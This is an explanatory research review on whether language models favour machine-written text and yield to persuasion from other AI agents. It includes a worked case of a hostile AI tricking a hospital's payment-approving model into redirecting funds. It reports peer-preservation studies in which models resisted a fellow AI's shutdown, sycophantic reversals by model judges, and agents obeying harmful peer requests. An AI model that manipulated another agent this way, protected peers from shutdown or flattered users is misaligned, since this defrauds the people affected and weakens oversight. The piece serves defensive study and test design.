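Posts on social networks built for AI agents, such as Moltbook, are hard to interpret as evidence of shared machine identity, even though the agents there write mainly to each other. An agent's owner can tell it what to write, or write the post and have the agent submit it. Even without the owner's involvement, an agent reads the earlier posts in a thread, and a model asked to continue a thread about machine solidarity will tend to do so, with plenty of science fiction it can draw on.

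A convincing study would need to identify posts written without human instructions and compare the same models on a platform they believed to be mostly human. It would also look at actions that require the agent to give something up. For example, an agent's refusal to hand over its owner's password is more informative than its earlier declaration of kinship with other AIs.

### Testing the appeal itself

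Soffer and colleagues measured how an AI label affects models' responses to a wrong answer, and the peer-preservation researchers measured how a record of cooperation with another model affects a model's response to that model's shutdown. Neither team tested whether models respond differently to a sender who asks for help on the ground that both are AIs than to one who makes a neutral request. That comparison would test the argument directly and wouldn't be difficult to run.

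A model would guard something, such as a customer database, and receive one request to release a record it should keep. The request would come in three versions. The first would be plain. The second would add the sentence "We are both AIs, and we should help each other." The third would replace "AIs" with "on the night shift". The plain version shows how often the model gives way without any appeal, and the night-shift version shows how much any appeal to fellowship adds. The effect of machine identity is what remains:

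effect = P(yields to "both AIs") − P(yields to "both on the night shift").

Suppose the model releases the record 4% of the time for the plain request, 8% when the request appeals to the night shift, and 9% when it appeals to AIs. Four of the five added percentage points would then come from the appeal to fellowship in general. Comparing only the 4% and 9% figures would wrongly suggest that the appeal to shared machine identity more than doubles the risk.

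Telling effects this small apart takes many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 8% requires about 550 runs of each version, and distinguishing 8% from 9% requires about 12,000 of each. The peer-preservation experiments usually use 50 or 100 runs per cell, which is too few to reliably detect a modest effect of shared identity. A large effect found in a few dozen runs would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

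The same design can include the plea from the peer-preservation scenarios. Half of the senders would add that if the model refuses, they will be deleted (for the AI) or fired (for the human). If the replicators are right that models protect both about equally, the plea should raise compliance by a similar amount for either sender, and the line about being fellow AIs should have little further effect.

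## How easily models are persuaded by other models

A model that ignores the statement "We are both AIs" may still be persuaded by an ordinary argument. Researchers have tested arguments far more often than appeals to machine identity. They usually have one model argue for a position and check whether a second model, the *listener*, adopts it.

### What the measures count

Ju and colleagues used 1,919 facts, each with a false version that a persuader had to defend. One persuader, for example, had to argue that Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he actually worked in Munich. Their formulas for the persuader's success and the listener's resistance are

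P(Mₚ) = E[ 1( Mᵣ( Mₚ(s, r, o\*), s, r ) = o\* ) ] and R(Mᵣ) = 1 − P(Mₚ).

Here s is the subject (Roth), r is the relation (worked in) and o\* is the false answer (Paris). The persuader Mₚ uses these to write a message, and the listener Mᵣ reads it and answers a question about where Roth worked. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the listener answers "Paris" and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the facts. A persuader that succeeds on 300 of 1,000 facts scores 0.3, and the listener's resistance is 0.7.

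This formula doesn't account for what the listener would have answered on its own. A model that has never heard of Roth and accepts Paris has adopted a false answer without abandoning a correct one. *Reasoning or Rambling?* avoids this problem by using only questions that the listener first answered correctly. The *persuasion rate* is the share of those questions on which the listener switches to the persuader's answer.

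Opinions have no right answer, so the same researchers counted a shift of one step, such as from support to neutral. They also ran some tests on a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, with

normalized change = (E − E₀) / (T − E₀),

where E₀ is the listener's first score, E its score after the argument and T the score the persuader wants. A listener that moves from 2 to 4 when the target is 5 has a normalized change of 2/3. This formula covers moves toward the target. Moves away from it get a negative score.

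### Who persuades whom

Ju and colleagues had four models persuade each other. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to move, and even the best persuader, the small open model Falcon 3 7B, succeeded less than half the time on average. They then had each model argue against a copy of itself and told the persuader to use one of eleven strategies from psychology. The table gives success rates for some of them. (GPT-4o's figures are averages over four groups of facts, weighted by size.)

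| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Fluency | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 20% |
| Conformity | 21% | 43% | 71% | 11% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 7% |

Flattery backfired on all four models. The fluency strategy, based on the finding that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read, was the only one in the table that helped with every model. This fits the idea that models favor text they find predictable, but it doesn't show that machine-written prose persuades better than human prose, because a model wrote every message.

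An adversary could also train its persuader. Ju and colleagues trained the three open models on examples of successful and failed messages. When the prompt named no strategy, success rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon but fell by 3.6 for Qwen. The gains were larger for some strategies that Llama had used badly, but the training did not produce a much stronger persuader.

Whether persuasion succeeds seems to depend more on the listener than on the persuader. *Reasoning or Rambling?* paired seven models, some tested both with and without reasoning, and found that weaker models were persuaded more often, while stronger models were only slightly better at persuading. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), reported a similar pattern for nine small open models. The best persuader scored only about a quarter higher than the worst, while the most easily persuaded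 listener moved about six times as far as the most resistant one.

Roy's more surprising claim is that good persuaders are also easy to persuade. The models played characters who argued about 1,500 propaganda statements. Roy asked each listener five questions about its belief in a statement before and after the argument, and measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ),

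where P is the belief before, Q the belief after, and M the average of the two. Mistral-Nemo was the best persuader and Phi-3-mini one of the next two, and these two models also moved the most as listeners. Roy suggests that their reasoning may be more flexible, which would help them both to invent arguments and to accept them.

The pattern isn't reliable, because Llama 3.1 8B was the other strong persuader and one of the most resistant listeners. The measure also ignores direction, so a listener that moves from 50% to 90% belief in a statement scores 0.10 (with natural logarithms), the same as one that moves from 50% to 10%. The persuaders could argue for or against each statement, so a large score doesn't show that the listener moved toward the side its persuader argued. Some of the change may be a reaction to a longer prompt.

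### Reasoning on both sides

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but other agents usually don't see it. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, persuaders that shared their reasoning along with their argument raised their persuasion rate on factual questions by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other material in tests on one pair of small models, with Hunyuan 7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5 7B as the listener.

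| What came with the argument | Persuasion rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Blank filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random fragments of words, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Blank filler raised the rate by 16.0 points, about four fifths of the 19.5-point gain from real reasoning. The rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of filler to 67.8% with 1,000. Stating the conclusion once within the filler raised it to about 73%, and repeating the conclusion added almost nothing.

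Content still matters, since reasoning from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse than no reasoning. That reasoning may have conflicted with the argument or included doubts about the false answer.

This test used one listener, a small model from 2024, and larger models may not be swayed by length in the same way. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models judged legal disputes, and the side that made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time with Qwen judges but 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro. The number of arguments isn't the same as length, but the result suggests that not all models prefer more text.

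Models are also harder to persuade when they reason. In models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, turning it on lowered the persuasion rate on factual questions by 3.4 points when the listener could not see the persuader's reasoning and by 10.4 points when it could. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step lowered the rate less.

The researchers also prompted the listeners to look for misleading or irrelevant statements and rely on their own knowledge. This lowered the persuasion rate for every listener they tested, though a persuader told about the prompt might get around it.

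Both results come from questions that the listener had already answered correctly, so a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. But that model would ignore teammates who correctly pointed out its mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt can block useful corrections too. Measuring good judgment would also require giving arguments for the right answer to a model that starts with the wrong one.

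### Influence along a chain

Agents often pass on each other's conclusions. *Reasoning or Rambling?* tested this by having one model try to persuade a second, which then argued to a third for whatever answer it ended up with.

On factual questions, influence tended to weaken when it passed through another model. Qwen3 32B persuaded Hunyuan 7B of a wrong answer 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time through Llama 3 8B. The researchers think the middle model often adopts a conclusion without being able to reconstruct the argument for it.

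Persuasion sometimes worked better through intermediaries. Llama 3 8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in 10.9% of cases on its own, 23.5% with one intermediary, 31.7% with two, and 21.2% with three. Swapping the order of the two intermediaries lowered the rate from 31.7% to 22.2%.

The researchers suggest that an intermediary may restate the argument in a style closer to the target's own. A simpler explanation is that the last speaker in the chain argues better than Llama 3 8B, which would also explain why the order matters. Testing this would require each intermediary to argue with DeepSeek-R1 without hearing from Llama first.

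### Judges that hear both sides

A judge should neither ignore the arguments on each side nor side with whoever speaks best. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The original judges had disagreed in every case, so either outcome was defensible. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both sides of every case.

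Each advocate appeared on either side at random. If the advocate's skill made no difference, each would therefore win about half its contests. For two advocates that meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the contests, the judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p = (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. If one advocate always wins, p reaches its maximum of 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the judges, so the better advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the pair that differed most, the stronger advocate won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

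The true values are probably somewhat lower. The formula uses the absolute size of the gap, so chance alone pushes the score above zero. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill would still score about 0.04.

A low score can also mean that a judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To check for this, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. They also asked each judge to decide a case with no arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result. In one version of the second test, the judge also saw its earlier decision.

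| Judge | Persuadability with two advocates | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Changed its decision after a one-sided argument | Same, with its earlier decision shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.12 | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% | 59% |
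| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability score with two advocates, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order changed, about as often as a coin flip would. It also gave in to most one-sided arguments, so its low score reflected a failure to judge. Gemini scored nearly as low, but for the better reason that it mostly kept its own view whatever the set-up.

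The Claude models showed a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it read only the opposing argument as part of the case, but 55% of the time when a user made the argument in reply to its decision. The researchers attribute this to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful.

These are the most recent models in the persuasion experiments. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the follow-up tests, so the last three columns use its 2026 successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest models changed their answers after one-sided arguments much less often than the open models did, except for Claude's response to user objections. A 7% to 19% rate is still substantial for a system that makes thousands of decisions. However, none of these changes was clearly a mistake, because the cases had no agreed right answer.

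To check whether the more persuasive models argued better, the researchers asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of a case. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the models consistently found it the least convincing. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard.

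### Do models believe machine-written passages over human ones?

The persuaders in these experiments were all models, so the results can't show whether a model believes machine-written text more than human-written text. The closest evidence comes from systems that answer questions by reading passages. Such a system may retrieve a passage from a collection like Wikipedia, have a model write one, or do both.

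*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models on questions paired with one machine-written passage and one retrieved passage, only one of which contained the right answer. The models tended to follow the machine-written passage even when it was wrong. The paper points to two causes: the machine-written passages resembled the question more closely, and the retrieved passages had been cut into pieces, which left some of them incomplete.

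Models' preference for generated passages has more to do with how well the passages fit the question and how complete they are than with who wrote them. Measurements of this preference can also be misleading, because a model tends to already agree with its own passage. Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly from memory and writes a passage for each containing the same wrong answer. It then reads each passage next to a correct one from Wikipedia and gives the wrong answer 70 times. It seems to favor its own passages by 70 to 30, but it was wrong all 100 times without any passages, so reading them moved it toward the human-written text.

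This explanation can't account for a model following an unrelated model's passage, unless the two share the same false belief, as models often do. But it fits Żatuchin's finding in this experiment that models gave extra favor to their own passages.

A later paper, *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yen-Shan Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that models showed no significant preference for their own text in two steps of a question-answering system. The models first rated how suitable individual passages were for a question, then answered questions after reading pairs of passages. Whether a passage was factually correct strongly influenced their answers, even when they had no prior knowledge of the subject.

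The two results may be compatible. Style has little influence when a reader is looking for a name or a date to answer a question, and much more when the reader is choosing a kettle from two descriptions. The preference for machine-written product pitches may therefore not carry over to belief in factual claims. Health advice seems to fall in between, since models in the experiment by Sun and colleagues trusted GPT-4o's answers more than professionals' answers. But a higher trust rating doesn't show that a model would drop a correct belief.

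In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect when persuasion happens in a dialogue. The signs appeared in the last one or two turns of machine-written dialogues, but around the middle of human ones. This difference may come from how the two collections were made, since the human dialogues were conversations about donating to charity that began with small talk and ended with goodbyes, while the machine-written ones went straight to the point.

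### The missing comparison

None of these experiments puts the same argument to the same model in a human-written and a machine-written version. The test would start with arguments by people, some for true answers and some for false ones. A model would rewrite each argument, keeping every claim and roughly the same length. The listener would answer the question alone first, and then read one of the versions with no author named. The quantity of interest is

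effect = P(switches after the machine version) − P(switches after the human version).

Length needs to be controlled especially carefully, because filler alone moved one listener by more than 20 points. Testing arguments for true answers is just as important. Suppose the machine versions move the listener from right to wrong 25% of the time, compared with 20% for the human versions. If they also move it from wrong to right 45% of the time, compared with 40%, then machine prose is more persuasive in general, and it helps the listener as well as harming it. If the increase appears only for false answers, machine prose is making the listener's judgment worse.

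An experiment would need about 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, or fewer if it used the same questions for both. People would also have to read the same pairs, as they did in the product experiment, because a rewritten argument might simply be clearer.

Researchers could also run the comparison on the 15 legal cases, because lawyers argued all of them before real courts. They could compare the lawyers' written arguments with a model's, using the same measure of persuadability. If the model's arguments were more persuasive, the result would be hard to interpret without expert readers, and the two law graduates' disagreements suggest that such a study would need many more than two experts.

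## Does the measured bias show that a defender AI can be turned?

A fraudster, either a person or an AI, might ask a model that approves a hospital's payments to send a supplier's next payment to a new bank account. Experiments on bias have found that models favor machine-written text. This seems to imply that the AI would have an advantage over the person, because a model that favors a text would trust its sender and so give way to the sender's arguments.

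The evidence for the parts of this argument comes from different experiments on different models, and tendencies don't always chain together. Suppose that, across many models, favoring machine text correlates at 0.6 with trusting machine senders, and trusting them correlates at 0.6 with giving way. The correlation between favoring and giving way can then lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) = 0.36 ± 0.64,

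which runs from −0.28 to 1. The models that most favor machine text could even be slightly harder to persuade. A positive link is certain only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, which takes two correlations of about 0.71 or more. Nobody seems to have measured either one.

### Who gets the advantage

The preference for machine-written text is well established only for product pitches and for models from 2023 and 2024. A request to change a bank account is a different kind of text, and models showed no such preference when choosing between literary passages.

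Even if the preference does extend to payment requests, a hostile AI wouldn't be the only one to benefit, because a human fraudster can have a chatbot write the message. Laurito and colleagues expect models to favor "LLM-assisted humans" along with AI agents, so the people at a disadvantage would be those who write for themselves, which few serious fraudsters would do.

An AI's skill at persuasion can also look like bias in the model it targets. Suppose the AI's messages fool the hospital's model 6% of the time and a person's messages fool it 3% of the time. If the same messages fool human clerks 10% and 5% of the time, the AI succeeds twice as often as the person with both audiences. In that case the AI is simply better at fraud, and the model has no special weakness for AI-written messages. The inference would be supported only if the AI's advantage were larger with models than with people.

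### From favor to trust

The selectors in the product experiment chose between two descriptions of the same kettle without knowing who had written either, so they didn't need to trust anyone. The halo effect that Laurito and colleagues suspect might extend to the sender of a message, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no senders.

Models' answers about trust poorly predict what they then do. Bo and colleagues compared how often each of their 2024 models favored a human expert over an algorithm in its trust ratings and in its bets. The median model favored the expert 2.62 times as often in its ratings as in its bets, and Claude 3 Haiku 8.52 times as often. For six of the eight models, the ratings favored one and the bets favored the other.

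In the January 2026 rerun, the mismatch reversed, with the newer models favoring the algorithm more often in their ratings than in their bets. Predicting behavior from stated trust would have been wrong for most of the models in 2024 and would have overestimated the newer models' lean toward algorithms in 2026.

### From trust to giving way

If trust made models yield, they should change their answers more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news outlet gave a figure between one third and three times the true value, and asked again. The 132 outlets ranged from highly reliable to very unreliable.

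The outlet's reliability made almost no difference. When two outlets made the same claim about the same question, the models shifted more in response to the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at taking its source's reliability into account.

The models had some knowledge of the outlets' reliability. When prompted to rate it, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with a composite of expert ratings. Under that prompt, how much a model changed its mind correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the outlet. So trust did affect how much the models yielded, but mostly once the prompt had brought it up. Instructing a defender AI to consider how trustworthy a sender is should therefore help when it judges senders well, but could make things worse when it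 misjudges them.

The models differed much more in how readily they gave way than in how they treated sources. When shown a false claim, GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 53%. All the sources were news outlets, so the experiment can't show what an AI label would do. Soffer and colleagues found that such a label made models follow a wrong majority more often. But the experiment does show that false claims can sway a model very easily even when their source makes little difference.

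Persuasion also works through channels that have little to do with trust, such as padding and confident phrasing, which human fraudsters can use too. Blank filler raised one small model's rate of yielding almost as much as real reasoning did. *Reasoning or Rambling?* also found that the listening model gave the most attention to statements of the conclusion and confident phrases, rather than the steps of the explanation. Hiding those words made persuasion much less successful.

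Similarly, in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), human participants' trust in AI didn't predict whether an AI persuaded them (β = 0.04, p = 0.62). This isn't direct evidence about models, but it is a reason not to assume that trust and persuasion are linked.

### A bias that decides ties

The biggest problem with the inference is that the choice experiments offered items of equal value, so even a weak preference could decide the outcome, whereas the hospital's model has good reasons to refuse the fraudster.

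Log-odds make it possible to compare a preference with reasons. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln( p / (1 − p) ),

which is 0 for an even choice, positive above 50% and negative below it. The selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, which is 2.09 in log-odds. People chose them 36% of the time, which is −0.58. The gap of 2.67 is a measure of the models' bias.

If reasons against the machine-written option subtract from the log-odds, reasons with a weight of 5 would make an otherwise indifferent model pick that option less than 1% of the time. The selectors' log-odds would fall from 2.09 to −2.91, so they would pick it about 5% of the time.

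| Weight of the reasons against the option | Chosen by the models | Chosen by a judge with the people's taste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the experiment) | 89% | 36% |
| 2 | 52% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

A preference that looks overwhelming when the kettles are equal mostly disappears when there is a strong reason to refuse. But in the lower rows the models' figures are still about 14 times the people's, because a gap of 2.67 always multiplies the odds by e^2.67. The objection shows that a biased defender would seldom fall for the fraud, but not that the bias is harmless.

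The table assumes that the effects of style and reasons add together, which nobody seems to have tested for this preference. Strong reasons might instead act as a veto that no amount of style can overcome. Style might also change how a model reads the reasons, for example by making a weak excuse look good, and then the bias would do more harm than the table suggests. Wang's experiments with praise for software tools show some of both. Praise did nothing for a tool that covered the wrong region, but it shifted one model by 1.7 in log-odds toward a tool whose limit was too small.

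Bo and colleagues' betting experiment allows a rough comparison of the weights of a label and of evidence in the same units. One adviser had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Let e be the weight of the track record and b the weight of the label "algorithm". The log-odds of backing the better adviser are e + b when the algorithm is better and e − b when the human is, so the published regression coefficients give both weights.

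| Models | Weight of the track record (e) | Weight of the label (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, 2024 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Larger, 2024 | 2.05 | 1.31 |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 3.38 | 0.73 |
| Larger, January 2026 | 4.38 | 1.07 |

The label's weight stayed at around 1, while the evidence counted for far more in the newer models. By this estimate, those models make better bets because they read the track record better, and a label might still sway them when the records are equal. The 2026 label weights are uncertain because they come from an effect that wasn't statistically significant. The calculation also can't test whether the two weights add, because two weights can always be chosen to fit two numbers. Adding a condition in which the better adviser is right 70% of the time would test this. If the weights add, the evidence weight e should shrink and the label weight b should stay the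 same.

Other experiments also find that models are easiest to move when they are undecided. *SWAY* (2026) measured how much more a model agrees with a position when the prompt nudges it toward that position rather than away from it. A Mistral model averaged 0.52 on moral judgments and 1.35 on judgments of which answer was better, probably because the latter are more ambiguous. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models gave in to a biased prompt more often when their answer without it had been wrong, which suggests that they were less sure of those answers, though they also abandoned some correct ones.

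*Reasoning or Rambling?* reports that models changed their minds more on opinions than on factual questions. That comparison is less reliable because a one-step shift counted as a success on opinions, and that is a smaller change than accepting a false answer.

The best evidence against the objection is the preference for machine-written passages in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024). When only the retrieved passage led to the right answer, models that read both it and a machine-written passage of about the same length answered just 15% to 22% of the questions correctly. The models also kept this preference when the machine-written passage contradicted what they would have answered from memory, so agreement with their own beliefs can't fully explain it. Llama 2 7B followed the machine-written passage about 73% of the time even when the other passage was the question set's own reference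 text.

Although one passage was right and the other wrong, they may have been tied as far as the models could tell. If a model has no information about who won a race and two passages name different winners, the smoother or more complete passage can decide its answer. The hospital's model is in the same position if the fraudster invents a plausible reason for the new account and the model can't check it. The reasons against paying might have a weight of 5 for an auditor and 1 for the model. A defender's ability to check a claim probably matters more than its preference for the prose.

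### Many attempts

A defender may face thousands of messages, and small differences grow with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a human fraudster's messages work 0.10% of the time and an AI's work 0.13% of the time, then over 1,000 attempts the human has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once and the AI has a 73% chance. The difference grows from 0.03 percentage points for a single attempt to about ten.

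The difference between 0.10% and 0.13% is 0.26 in log-odds, about a tenth of the gap in the product experiment. If the full gap of 2.67 applied here, the AI's messages would work 1.4% of the time. The AI would have an even chance of at least one success after 49 attempts, compared with 693 for the human.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a 5% or 0.1% failure rate settles the question, but most of the danger in the example comes from the number of attempts. The human fraudster succeeds 63% of the time and could match the AI's 73% by sending 1,300 messages instead of 1,000. Even the full gap is equivalent to sending only about 14 times as many messages, and a program can outpace a person by far more than that. An AI attacker's volume would therefore be a concern for a hospital even if its model had no bias.

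The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that refuses a request because the account isn't in the supplier's records will probably refuse the next 50 versions for the same reason. If the hospital blocks changes to an account after 20 refused requests, the chances of success fall to 2.0% for the human and 2.6% for the AI. That limit lowers the chances much more than removing the bias would.

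### Obeying a role

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that models acted on harmful requests from peer agents. Models may do this because they trust other machines, but their role in the system could also explain it. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides up the work and the other agents carry out what it asks. Those agents may obey because following such messages is their job, and they might obey a human coordinator just as readily.

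Some of the evidence suggests that models respond more to another party's role than to whether it is an AI. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a safety credential made models yield more to a wrong majority than the label "AI assistant" did, although the credential didn't place the model in the majority's group. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that appeals to authority produced more yielding than other cues, whether the model's own answer had been right or wrong. In the replication of the peer-preservation experiments, models protected a human colleague about as much as an AI one.

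Kinship is still a possible explanation. An arbitrary color label also changed conformity, even though a color carries no authority. In *Truth or Tribe*, agents favored peers with similar personas more as the problems became more complex. But these personas were invented characters, so the result doesn't show that models treat other AIs as kin.

A hostile agent might do better posing as a colleague with a routine request than as a boss. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier research in which claims of authority backfired and agents presented as peers persuaded people better than agents presented as supervisors. It suggests that models may also respond differently to peers and supervisors.

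The hospital would need to know the difference, which is easy to test. The researchers would send the model the same improper request from an AI coordinator, a human coordinator, an AI outsider and a human outsider. If the model complied 12%, 11%, 3% and 2% of the time, respectively, the coordinator's role would add nine percentage points and being an AI would add one.

In that case, hiding whether senders are machines would barely help. The hospital should instead verify that messages come from the coordinator and limit what the coordinator can order, because anyone who takes over the coordinator's account gains its authority. If the AI senders did much better in both roles, hiding the sender's type would help. Soffer and colleagues recommend checking agents' claimed identities outside the conversation, which makes sense under either explanation.

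### A test of bias and susceptibility together

An incomplete search of work published up to October 2026 found no study that measured both a model's preference for machine-written text and its susceptibility to hostile machine-written arguments. Soffer and colleagues came close. They compared AI and human sources of the same wrong answers in the same 12 models, but they didn't measure whether those models preferred machine-written text, and the wrong answers were to quiz questions, so they harmed no one.

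A better study would use about 30 models from many developers, including current ones, and give each model three tasks.

The first measures each model's preference for machine-written text. The model chooses between human-written and machine-written pitches for the same product, with the same facts in each, and sees each pair in both orders. Its score is its log-odds of choosing the machine-written pitch minus the log-odds for a large panel of people. This is the same measure that gave 2.67 in the product experiment, calculated separately for each model.

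The second measures trust, and *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) provides a template. In its game, a model has to work out which of two urns a colored chip came from. It sees a chip itself and also hears a report from another participant, whose description the researchers vary. It can discard the report, and if it keeps the report, its final belief reveals how reliable it took the participant to be. Suppose one urn is 70% red, the other is 30% red, and a model with no other evidence hears a report of red. If it treats the reporter as right with probability q, its odds on the mostly red urn should become

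(0.3 + 0.4q) / (0.7 − 0.4q).

A model that moves from 50% to 60% has odds of 1.5, which means q = 0.75. Researchers could describe the reporter as an AI in some sessions and as a person in others, then compare the two values of q. One advantage over asking for a trust rating is that the model has to act on its trust.

The third task puts the model in charge of the hospital's payments. People write requests to change an account, some honest and some fraudulent, and another model rewrites each one with the same claims and about the same length. Each defender sees the versions separately, and can check some claims against the hospital's records. The outcome is

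gap = log-odds(pays after the machine version) − log-odds(pays after the human version),

calculated separately for fraudulent and honest requests. A model whose gap is larger for fraudulent requests is worse at telling fraud from honest business when a machine writes the request. Human clerks would judge the same requests for comparison.

The sender's label and role would each vary independently of the prose. The researchers could also tell the model that it is a different model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT and Gemini models judged job candidates aligned with their own developer's system or with a rival's. The models favored the candidate aligned with their own developer's system more strongly when the prompt stated their true identity than when it gave them the rival's. If an appeal to kinship works through identity, a false identity should likewise change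 which senders' appeals work.

A positive correlation across models between taste and the gap for fraudulent requests would support the inference. A correlation between taste and the overall rate of paying fraudsters wouldn't, because weak models are easier for anyone to persuade. If they also liked machine prose more, the two would rise together without either causing the other. The analysis should therefore also control for each model's general ability.

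The study would need roughly 30 models at minimum. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 29 models, and measurement error makes the true correlation look smaller. If a model pays 5% of fraudulent requests and sees 500 of each version, the standard error of its gap in log-odds is about 0.29. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4 across models, a true correlation of 0.6 will then appear as about 0.49. If the measured correlation were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.36, so a study of this size could rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Models from one developer also resemble each other, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

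Changing one model's preference would give stronger evidence than comparing different models. Researchers could train several copies of a model on product choices, rewarding some for choosing machine-written pitches and others for choosing human-written ones, and then test every copy on the payments task without training them on it. If the copies trained to prefer machine-written text also paid more of the machine-written frauds, with no change on the human-written ones, the bias would be a cause of the vulnerability. If the copies differed in their product choices but handled the frauds equally well, the product-pitch experiments would be weak evidence about defenders.
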